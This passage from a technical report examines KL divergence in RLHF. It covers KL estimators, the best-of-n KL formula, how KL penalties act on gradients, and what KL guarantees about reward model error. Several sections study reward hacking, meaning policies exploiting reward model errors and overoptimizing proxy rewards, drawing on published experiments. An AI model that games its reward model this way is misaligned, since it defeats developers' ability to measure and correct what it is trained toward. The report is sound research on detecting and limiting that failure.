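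It also happens in ordinary training, where the responses often come from a slightly older version of the policy, π_old. The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each response's log ratio by π(y|x)/π_old(y|x). Amini and colleagues point out that the usual estimate in open-source PPO libraries applies this weight but uses the old policy's log ratio. Its average is then

KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_old)

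so it is too low by however far the policy has moved since it produced the samples. The error is small if the updates are small. Correcting it for whole responses has a price, because the weights multiply over tokens and, as Shah and colleagues note, can vary wildly for long texts.

### The formula for best-of-n

For best-of-n sampling, researchers usually skip estimation and use log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this formula, rank all responses to a prompt by their reward model score, and let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than a given one. If there are no ties and each single response is very unlikely, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the reference policy. The best of n samples has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is therefore n·u^(n−1). Since the reference density is 1, this is also the density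 ratio, and the KL is the average of its logarithm:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]

E[log u] = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du = −1/n

Substituting the second line into the first gives log n − (n − 1)/n. Neither the reward model nor the policy appears in the result.

Real responses are discrete, and *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is then only an upper bound on the KL. In the paper's simplest example, two responses are equally likely and one always scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n samples are the worse one, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy approaches always giving the better response, so its KL approaches log 2 but never exceeds it.

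| n | Formula (nats) | True KL in the example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

Mroueh (2024) gives a shorter proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that also covers infinitely many possible responses and, under a further condition, rewards with ties. He calculates the KL between the largest of n exponential random variables and a single one, which is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Converting those variables into scores and responses can merge several values into one, which can never raise the KL, so the formula is an upper bound. It is exact if scores vary continuously and no two responses share a score.

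Ties matter even when responses are long. If a checker returns only pass or fail, half of the reference policy's solutions pass, and ties are broken at random, the true KL stays below log 2 for every n. If a reward model gave every response the same score, the policy would not change and the true KL would be zero, but the formula would still give 5.91 nats for n = 1,000.

When every response has its own score, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two samples from the reference policy are identical. If that probability is one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. So the formula should be very accurate for long, open-ended answers with finely graded scores, but it fails for short factual ones. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula clearly too high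 at n of about 20. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, so the results do not show how common it is.

They propose a better estimate that needs only ε, the probability that the reference policy gives to the selected response. Writing q = (1 − ε)ⁿ for the probability that n samples would all miss that response, it is

q · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/ε)

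If the response is very rare, q is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the old formula. If the response is common enough that n samples almost certainly include it, the estimate approaches log(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always gives that response. The estimate never exceeds the old formula. It is conjectured to be at least the true KL on average, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

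A related method draws responses from the reference policy until one reaches a chosen score. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the reference is log(1/p), where p is the probability that a reference sample reaches the score. Beirami and colleagues show that if the first success comes on attempt M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of this KL. For example, if the first success comes on the fourth attempt, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83 nats.

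Published curves of reward against KL for best-of-n, including those of Gao and colleagues, may overstate the KL of some policies but never understate it. In comparisons with reinforcement learning, where researchers estimate KL from log ratios, any such error makes best-of-n look worse.

### The KL in the log and the KL in the penalty

An accurate estimate of the KL can still give the wrong gradient when used as a penalty. Training needs to know how the KL changes with the policy's weights. Changing the weights changes both the log ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response. Differentiating an estimate on a fixed batch accounts only for the change in the log ratios.

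Tang and Munos show that differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages zero, because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1. A penalty built this way adds noise and does nothing to hold the policy near the reference. In their simulation, the KL rose over time when they tried to minimize it with this gradient. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the KL in the opposite direction. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL. These results treat the whole response as a single choice. Applied token by token, even k2 gives only part of the gradient.

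Developers can instead subtract the estimate from the reward, as early RLHF systems did with k1. Shah and colleagues compared both placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with responses sampled from the current policy.

| Estimator | Placement | Gradient correct on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Subtracted from the reward | Yes | Stable |
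| k1 | Differentiated in the loss | No | Unstable |
| k3 | Subtracted from the reward | No | Collapsed |
| k3 | Differentiated in the loss | No | Stable |

The GRPO algorithm popularized differentiating k3 in the loss. This method trained stably but led to weaker models than subtracting k1 from the reward. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave Qwen a relative improvement of about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were about 16% and 4%. Using either estimator in both the reward and the loss also gives a correct gradient when the samples are current, and in a shorter run these versions also beat k3 in the loss alone.

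The KL(π‖π_ref) estimate logged in a GRPO run can thus be sound while the penalty acts on something closer to KL(π_ref‖π). Shah and colleagues measured KL(π_ref‖π) at several checkpoints and found it lower with k3 in the loss than with k1 in the reward, as expected if the k3 penalty acts in that direction. Two runs with the same β can therefore be constrained quite differently.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) correct for samples from an older policy by multiplying each token's k1 or k3 by an importance weight before differentiating. This gives the correct gradient for the token-level KL, but not for the sequence-level KL. The training libraries veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL have settings that put k1 in the reward.

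Reducing gradient noise also seems to help. Amini and colleagues trained 18 film-review models with a Rao-Blackwellized gradient and 18 with the plain one, over a range of β. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% used the Rao-Blackwellized gradient.

Measuring a finished policy's KL divergence from the reference requires no gradient. Whatever penalty was used in training, one can sample new responses from the policy, compute their probabilities under both the policy and the reference, and average the log ratios.

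## What does a KL value guarantee about reward model error?

This section assumes that the reward model was trained on the reference policy's responses to the same prompts that the optimized policy now answers. Even then, a KL value alone guarantees nothing about reward model error. It does limit how far any feature of the responses, such as their length or tone, can have shifted. Limiting the error also requires knowing something about the errors themselves, such as their range or how rare the extreme ones are.

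### Features of a response

A feature is anything one can compute from a response, such as its length, its tone, or whether it contains an exploit (something the reward model wrongly rewards). The data-processing inequality says that the KL between two policies' distributions over a feature never exceeds the KL between their distributions over whole responses. This is because, by the chain rule, the KL over responses equals the KL over the feature plus the average KL among responses with the same feature value, and the second term is never negative.

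For a yes-or-no feature, let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that have it, and q the share of the policy's responses. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose an exploit appears in 1 in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses. It can appear in at most 3.7% of the trained policy's responses at a KL of 0.1 nats, 22% at 1 nat and 39% at 2 nats. Every response could contain it once the KL reaches log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

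Reward model error is a feature of the response, so KL limits how far the distribution of that error can shift. But KL depends only on probabilities, so a policy that produces an exploit 22% of the time has the same KL whether the reward model overrates the exploit by one point or by a hundred. Limiting the mean error therefore also requires information about the size of the errors.

### Four limits

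The table groups four limits by what one must know about the reward model's errors on the reference policy's responses. The last column applies them to the four-answer policy from the start of this report, which has a KL divergence of 0.46 nats from the reference policy. Suppose the reward model overrates answer 4 by one point and scores the other answers correctly. The mean error is then 0.1 for the reference policy and 0.4 for the four-answer policy.

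| What one knows | Limit for the policy | Highest mean error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The errors span a range of at most M | The mean error changes by at most M·√(KL/2) | 0.58 |
| The errors are sub-Gaussian with scale σ | The mean error changes by at most σ·√(2·KL) | 0.51 |
| The mean squared error | The mean absolute error is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root | 0.47 |
| The mean absolute error | The mean absolute error is at most the largest density ratio times the known value | 0.40 |

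If the reward model's error is known to lie within a range of width M, the KL divergence limits how much the mean error can rise from one policy to the other. The total variation distance between two policies is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a share t raises the mean error by at most t·M, even if it all moves from the responses with the lowest error to those with the highest. Pinsker's inequality caps the total variation at √(KL/2), so the mean error can rise by at most M·√(KL/2). Wahi (2026) derives the limit this way in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* and warns that it can be loose.

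A larger KL allows a larger change in error but does not cause one. In Wahi's example, the reference policy gives three outputs equally often, and the reward model overrates only the second, by one point. A policy with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15% has a KL of 0.28 nats, and its mean error falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy, with 33%, 40% and 27%, has a KL of only 0.013 nats, but its mean error rises to 0.40. That rise of 0.067 is most of the 0.082 that the limit allows.

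**Sub-Gaussian errors.** Errors are sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every number λ,

log E_ref[exp(λ(err − mean err))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses. Roughly, extreme errors are then no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The derivation uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function h of the response:

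E_π[h] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(h)]

Setting h to λ(err − mean err) and dividing by λ shows that the mean error rises by at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. This bound is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2·KL). Applying the same argument to −err shows that the mean error also falls by at most σ·√(2·KL). Mroueh states the result for rewards, but the proof works for any function of the response, including the error.

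If the errors are exactly normally distributed, a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(λ·err) reaches the limit. Optimizing the error itself would produce this policy.

If σ is 0.5 points, the film-review policy that Amini and colleagues measured at 6.76 nats could have a mean error 1.8 points above the reference policy's. If the reward model overrates one of two equally good responses by 1.8 points, it predicts that 86% of people will prefer that response.

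The sub-Gaussian condition is hard to check. At 10 nats, a policy could write nothing but responses of a kind that makes up e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, of the reference policy's output. A test set of a few thousand reference responses would probably contain none of them. Mroueh gives a version of the bound for somewhat fatter tails, with an extra term proportional to KL, but no finite bound of this type exists for heavy-tailed errors.

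**Known mean squared error.** Write w for the density ratio of a response. An average over the policy's responses equals an average over the reference policy's responses weighted by w, so the policy's mean absolute error is E_ref[w·|err|]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_ref[w·|err|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²]) · √(E_ref[err²])

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of w² under the reference policy, minus one. The first factor is therefore √(1 + χ²), which Kenton Tang and colleagues call an "amplification factor" in their bound on reward model error. In the four-answer example, the average of w² is 2.21, so the factor is 1.49. Multiplying it by the root mean squared error of 0.32 gives 0.47.

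**Known mean absolute error.** The last limit comes from replacing w in E_ref[w·|err|] with its largest value. In the example, the largest density ratio is 4 and the mean absolute error under the reference policy is 0.1, so the limit is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The policy's actual mean error equals this limit because the reward model errs only on the answer whose probability grew by the largest factor.

The last two limits depend on where developers set the zero point of the scores, because a constant offset counts as error. The first two concern only changes in the mean, which a constant offset does not affect.

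### Where the limits stop helping

The first limit is uninformative from 2 nats upwards. At 2 nats, √(KL/2) is 1, so the limit on the change in mean error is M, which no policy could exceed anyway. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a tighter limit in this range by replacing √(KL/2) with √(1 − exp(−KL)). This limit stays below M at any finite KL, but it is already 93% of M at 2 nats.

Many policies exceed 2 nats. The lowest per-token KL that Li and colleagues report is 0.04 nats, for a model they rewarded for writing correct programs. At that rate, a response reaches 2 nats after 50 tokens. Best-of-n sampling passes 2 nats at n = 20. One can calculate all the limits for best-of-n, because Mroueh gives formulas for the total variation and χ², and the density ratio n·u^(n−1) never exceeds n.

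| | n = 4 | n = 20 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.64 | 2.05 | 5.91 |
| Change in mean error, from KL and range | 0.56M | No information | No information |
| Change in mean error, from total variation and range | 0.47M | 0.81M | 0.99M |
| Change in mean error, if sub-Gaussian | 1.1σ | 2.0σ | 3.4σ |
| Multiplier of root mean squared error | 1.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Multiplier of mean absolute error | 4 | 20 | 1,000 |

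The sub-Gaussian limit grows slowly and remains useful at high KL, but it requires knowing the most about rare errors. The two multipliers grow quickly but require only averages.

A high KL always means a weak chi-squared limit. Over the policy's responses, 1 + χ² is the average density ratio, E_π[exp(log ratio)], and KL is the average log ratio. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL). The multiplier √(1 + χ²) is therefore at least exp(KL/2), which is 2.7 at 2 nats, 29 at 6.76 nats and 148 at 10 nats.

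Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model's root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is 0.1. From 4.6 nats upwards, the chi-squared limit is at least 1, which is the largest possible error. The error can be that large at 4.6 nats. If the reward model gives a score of 1 to worthless responses that make up 1% of the reference policy's output, and scores everything else correctly, its root mean squared error is 0.1. A policy that writes only those responses has a KL divergence of log 100 = 4.6 nats and a mean error of 1.

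### Reward model training controls the average error

Developers fit a reward model by minimizing its average loss over the comparisons. A low average loss on the reference policy's responses suggests that most errors are small, but the model can still make large errors on rare responses. If we know only the average error on the reference policy's responses, a KL value does not limit the average error on a new policy's responses, because the new policy can make rare responses fairly common while KL stays small.

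The table shows this for a reward model whose errors all fall on one rare kind of response. The error is scaled to keep the root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses at 0.1. The last two columns give the highest mean error that a policy can reach at a KL of 1 nat and at a χ² of 1.

| Share of reference responses | Error on each | Highest share at KL = 1 | Highest mean error at KL = 1 | Highest mean error at χ² = 1 |
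|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2 | 22% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 9.5% | 9.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a trillion | 100,000 | 4.3% | 4,300 | 0.10 |

The mean error at 1 nat is unbounded, even though the average error on the reference policy's responses stays the same. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves the general pattern. If responses have probability p under the reference policy, the highest probability a policy can give them at a fixed KL shrinks only like 1/log(1/p) as p approaches 0. At a fixed χ², it shrinks like √p, which is fast enough to offset the growing errors in the table. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) derives the same rate for KL and describes the difference as "a much stronger amplification of rare events".

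Errors of 100,000 points are not realistic, and the first limit applies again if the maximum error is known. However, the usual reward model has no built-in maximum, because its score comes from a linear output layer, as Mroueh notes. The first row of the table is realistic enough to matter, and in that row the policy's mean error is seven times the root mean squared error that a developer would measure on the reference policy's responses.

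Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) analyse the case assumed here, in which both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization and that χ² is a better measure of uncertainty about the reward. Their analysis centres on the coverage coefficient, which is the density ratio of the policy to the reference, averaged over the policy's responses, and equals 1 + χ². In the strongest guarantees of this type, the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy depends on that policy's coverage coefficient.

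The chi-squared limit gives a rough estimate of how many more comparisons the reward model needs as the policy moves away from the reference. If the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, keeping the limit at its value for the reference policy takes 1 + χ² times as many. That factor is about 500 for best-of-1,000 and at least 22,000 for any policy at 10 nats. These figures describe the worst case, in which the errors are largest where the density ratio is highest. A reward model that generalizes well to new responses would need far fewer comparisons.

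KL does not usefully limit the largest density ratio either. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that the ratio for an outcome with reference probability p is at most exp(KL/p + 1). For p = 0.001 and a KL of 1 nat, the true maximum is about 221, because the outcome's probability can rise to about 22% (see the table). The paper's bound gives e^1001, and a second bound in the same paper gives 708. Even without a KL limit, the ratio cannot exceed 1,000, because no probability exceeds 1. Most whole responses have reference probabilities far below 0.001, so the ratio for a single response can be extremely large at a modest KL.

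A KL penalty in training does cap the density ratio under ideal conditions. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers scores between 0 and R and a policy that exactly maximizes the penalized reward. That policy's density ratio for a response is exp(r(x, y)/β) divided by a normalizing constant. The exponential is at most exp(R/β) and the constant is at least 1, so the ratio is at most exp(R/β). With R = 1, the cap is 2.7 at β = 1 but 22,000 at β = 0.1. The cap is far too high to be useful at the small β values in many recent training runs, and real training does not find the exact maximum.

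### Why the direction matters

KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference policy's responses, can almost entirely miss a new kind of output from the policy.

Li and colleagues analysed this in October 2026. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy 95% of the time and gives a new kind of response the other 5%. Every response keeps at least 95% of its reference probability, so log(π_ref/π) is at most −log 0.95, and KL(π_ref‖π) is at most about 0.051 nats, however strange the new responses are. The yes-or-no inequality gives a lower bound on KL(π‖π_ref) that grows as the new responses become less likely under the reference policy.

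| Share of reference responses that are of the new kind | KL(π_ref‖π), at most | KL(π‖π_ref), at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.15 |
| 1 in a million | 0.051 | 0.49 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.051 | 1.18 |

They also simulated the effect with a normal distribution as the reference, moving 5% of the probability to a point six standard deviations from the mean. KL(π_ref‖π) was 0.0505 nats and KL(π‖π_ref) was 0.704. The new outputs are even harder to detect from KL(π_ref‖π) when the rest of the distribution also shifts. With a shift of half a standard deviation, adding the new outputs raised KL(π_ref‖π) only from 0.120 to 0.171 nats, but raised KL(π‖π_ref) from 0.120 to 0.819.

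The two directions of KL can also rank real policies differently. When Li and colleagues compared correctness and brevity training on the larger Qwen3-4B, KL(π‖π_ref) was 1.01 nats per token for correctness and 4.18 for brevity. KL(π_ref‖π) was 0.68 for correctness and 0.15 for brevity, so by that measure the brevity policy appeared to have changed less. On programming tasks, both directions gave the same ranking.

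KL(π_ref‖π) detects lost behaviour better than KL(π‖π_ref) does. When Li and colleagues simulated a reference distribution with two separate peaks and a policy that kept only one, KL(π_ref‖π) was 8.31 nats and KL(π‖π_ref) was 0.689. Losing a kind of response may matter to users, but it does not give the reward model anything unfamiliar to score.

A growing KL(π‖π_ref) indicates greater risk only if errors can grow as responses become more unusual. If the errors have a known range M, moving 5% of the probability changes the mean error by at most 0.05M, no matter which responses receive it. In that case, KL(π‖π_ref) overstates the risk, and the low value of KL(π_ref‖π) reflects it more accurately. If the errors have no known maximum, moving the same 5% could increase the mean error without limit.

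Mroueh's sub-Gaussian limit also has a version that uses KL(π_ref‖π), but its σ describes the reward model's errors on responses from π instead of π_ref. A developer would already need to know how the reward model behaves on responses from π to apply this version.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters when it is used as a penalty. The common GRPO penalty acts on KL(π_ref‖π), so a policy that starts using an exploit in 5% of its responses increases the penalized quantity by only about 0.05 nats, even if the reference policy almost never produces that exploit.

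## Does reward model error rise predictably with KL in experiments?

In experiments that hold the reward model and optimization method fixed, true reward usually follows a smooth curve as KL grows. It rises, levels off and often falls, while the reward model's scores keep rising. The curve differs between reward models and methods, so a KL that was harmless in one setup can be far too high in another.

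### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure true reward at many stages of optimization, but collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and defined its score, the gold reward, as the true reward.

A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same instruction, and the team always labeled the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They set aside 10% of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold reward throughout.

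This setup favours KL because the reference policy wrote the responses in the comparisons, so distance from the reference policy was also distance from the reward model's training distribution D. The team shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

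### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues wrote d for √KL and found that the gold reward R followed a different formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In terms of KL, the best-of-n formula is α√KL − β·KL. The coefficient α describes the gain, and β describes how quickly it fades. Both vary with the method and the reward model.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
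|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | e^(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's KL | 7.4 times the peak's KL |

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its peak gold reward of 1 at 4 nats (about 150 samples). At 16 nats, the policy is no better than the reference. One caption in the paper gives the maximum best-of-n reward as α/2β, but α/2β is the value of d at which the reward peaks.

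Both curves are fairly flat near the top. A policy at half the KL of the peak has 91% of the maximum gain under the best-of-n formula and 95% under the other, so a developer who stops somewhat early loses little.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted gold rewards well at larger values of n than the team used to choose it. They chose it from results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula from low to high KL, but they had chosen it after seeing the high-KL results. That formula cannot hold near zero KL, where its slope is infinite. A version with log(1 + d) avoids this problem but extrapolated substantially worse.

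For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size, and only β fell as the reward models grew. Small changes in β can move that peak a long way because β is in an exponent. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 106 nats to about 403. The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

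The strongest argument for KL as a measure of distribution shift comes from comparing policies of two sizes, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The result was similar with a much larger reward model, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

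To use these curves for a new reward model, a developer must first estimate α and β, either from gold scores at several KL values or from existing measurements of a series of similar reward models.

### From gold reward to reward model error

Reward model error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. The proxy reward was the harder of the two to predict, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for it. At high KL it seemed to grow roughly in proportion to √KL, but their extrapolations were too low, so a forecast of the error based on them would also have been too low.

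If we treat the proxy reward as a·√KL anyway, the error for best-of-n is

(a − α)·√KL + β·KL

With a = 1.5 in the example above, the error is 0.75 at 1 nat, 2 at 4 nats (the peak) and 3.75 at 9 nats. The error grows from the start and doesn't jump at the peak. Past the peak, it starts growing faster than the proxy reward.

If the fitted formula held at every KL, its term in KL would mean that the errors have fatter tails than sub-Gaussian ones, because the mean of sub-Gaussian errors can rise at most in proportion to √KL. Mroueh's limit for somewhat fatter tails also has one term in √KL and one in KL. Measurements up to 10 nats cannot show whether the formula holds at every KL.

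Gao and colleagues attribute the two terms to different causes. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy reward selects for both parts in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward, and the gold reward never falls. It did fall in the experiments, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation.

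They expect that the gold reward falls mostly because of responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and continue to reward length where it no longer helps. This explanation fits with treating KL as a measure of distribution shift, but they did not test it by changing the training data at a fixed KL. Noise with a different distribution could also make the gold reward fall.

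If outdated training data is the cause, retraining the reward model during optimization should help. Suppose developers do this in k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k, with the same coefficients every time. The reinforcement learning formula then gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Four rounds would add about 1.4βd to the gold reward. The team did not test this prediction, which assumes that √KL adds up from one round to the next.

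All these curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less regular. The paper includes the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the response with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 samples it was a tornado, at −0.34. With 30,000 it was a pothole, at 0.55, so even the gold reward model scored this wrong answer above the correct one.

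### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at the same KL

PPO reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward and for the same amount of overoptimization. In PPO, KL grew roughly with the square of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with log n.

Maximizing reward doesn't necessarily produce high KL. The policy that exactly maximizes the penalized reward, with β again as the weight of the KL penalty, has the lowest KL of any policy with the same average proxy reward, because a policy with the same reward and a lower KL would have a smaller penalty. Selection methods come close to that minimum. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studied a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of samples. Its KL was at most 0.007 nats above the minimum when proxy scores were spread evenly between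 0 and 1. Under the same assumption, ordinary best-of-n is within 0.03 nats of the minimum.

PPO without a KL penalty has no term that discourages policy changes that don't affect the reward. Gao and colleagues note that such changes can raise KL while proxy and gold reward stay the same, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while KL stays low. They therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized.

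PPO and best-of-n looked more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. Early on, PPO had the larger error at a given proxy reward, but it later reached a higher peak in gold reward.

Similar algorithms may still follow the same curve of reward against KL. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm on summarization and dialogue, using a range of KL penalties. At each KL, both earned about the same score from the reward model, and the differences seemed to be mostly noise. This score is only a proxy reward, so the two algorithms could differ in reward model error.

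### Replications with other methods

Direct alignment methods train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They treat β times the log ratio as the reward of a response, apart from a constant for each prompt. The average of this reward over the policy's own responses is β times the KL, so KL is effectively a rescaled average of the proxy reward.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three direct alignment methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Under weak KL constraints (low β), models did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then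 got worse as KL kept rising.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. The results therefore support √KL as the scale but do not favour either formula.

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues found that policy size had a large effect. Under the same constraints, the smallest model reached much higher KLs and started to overoptimize almost immediately. The two findings are compatible, because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models also did better in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Correcting for response length made the model worse at low KL and did not prevent overoptimization at high KL.

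Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n and related selection methods, any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The theorem also requires that true reward change direction at most once as proxy score increases. Suppose a response has true reward 1 if its proxy score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. A developer who saw the first fall and assumed there was only one turning point would miss the later recovery. More realistically, a reward model could have several kinds of error that dominate at different KLs.

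They also repeated the gold reward experiment with small proxy reward models of 44 million parameters. The reference policy generated 12,600 responses to each prompt, enough for best-of-n to reach a KL of about 8.4 nats. They varied the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 80,000 and added errors to 25% of the labels in some runs. With some proxies, the gold reward rose and then fell. Others conflicted with the gold reward from the beginning, so any selection made the responses worse. The standard KL formula gave the same values for the good and bad proxies.

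Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer an explanation for the square root in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A policy at K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), by the same argument that limits sub-Gaussian errors. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also bounds the gain in true reward by a multiple of √KL.

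The amount of preference data sets a second ceiling. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and a policy can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt. The largest of N normally distributed values is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. If a share p of responses suits a given prompt, the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the data ceiling becomes the binding limit at 8.7 nats. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this point by only 0.7 nats.

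This explains the rise in gold reward and a ceiling, but not the fall. To show that policies can come near the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons. This proxy's average error is zero for every policy, whatever the KL. In the model, going beyond the ceiling therefore brings no benefit but does no harm, so the overoptimization seen in practice must come from proxies that are not ideal.

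Their experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that range of M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, while √(log M) fitted better for the larger ones. The pattern was the same when they reweighted the reference policy's responses by exp(r/β) instead of using best-of-n. This reweighting approximates the ideal result of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, so the differences Gao and colleagues observed may be due more to PPO than to the objective.

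### Different results at similar KL

Some later experiments conflict with the finding that policies of different sizes begin to overoptimize at the same KL. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained summarization policies of three sizes with a reward for varied output in place of a KL penalty. With a low enough learning rate, KL rose steadily in the 1 and 6.9 billion parameter models without a collapse in quality. The 2.8 billion parameter model overoptimized severely at similar KLs. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the KL a policy can safely reach depends on the model.

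Each configuration had only one run, so chance could explain why the middle size did worst. The reward models may also have differed between sizes, since the paper describes the usual practice of building the reward model from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. Even so, the result is a reason not to reuse one model's KL limit for another.

Changing only the reward model can have the same effect. *APLOT* (2025) tested several reward models using best-of-n at the same nominal KLs and on the same 300 prompts, which were unlike the reward models' training data. A larger gold reward model scored the chosen responses. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gold reward levelled off or fell beyond 2 nats for several of the reward models, but kept rising over the whole range for the one the paper proposes.

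In a similar case from robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) trained policies on different visual rewards and measured each final policy's KL from the initial policy. Some policies ended at nearly the same KL, and the differences in KL did not explain which ones performed well.

### Penalty sweeps

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in PPO, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a lower KL on the same curve, so it affected gold reward in the same way as stopping an unpenalized run early.

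However, the proxy reward at a given KL was higher with a penalty, while the gold reward was the same, so the reward model error was larger. KL therefore did not determine the error even with the same algorithm, policy and reward model. This is probably because the penalty suppresses changes that raise KL without raising the proxy reward, so more of the KL comes from changes that raise both.

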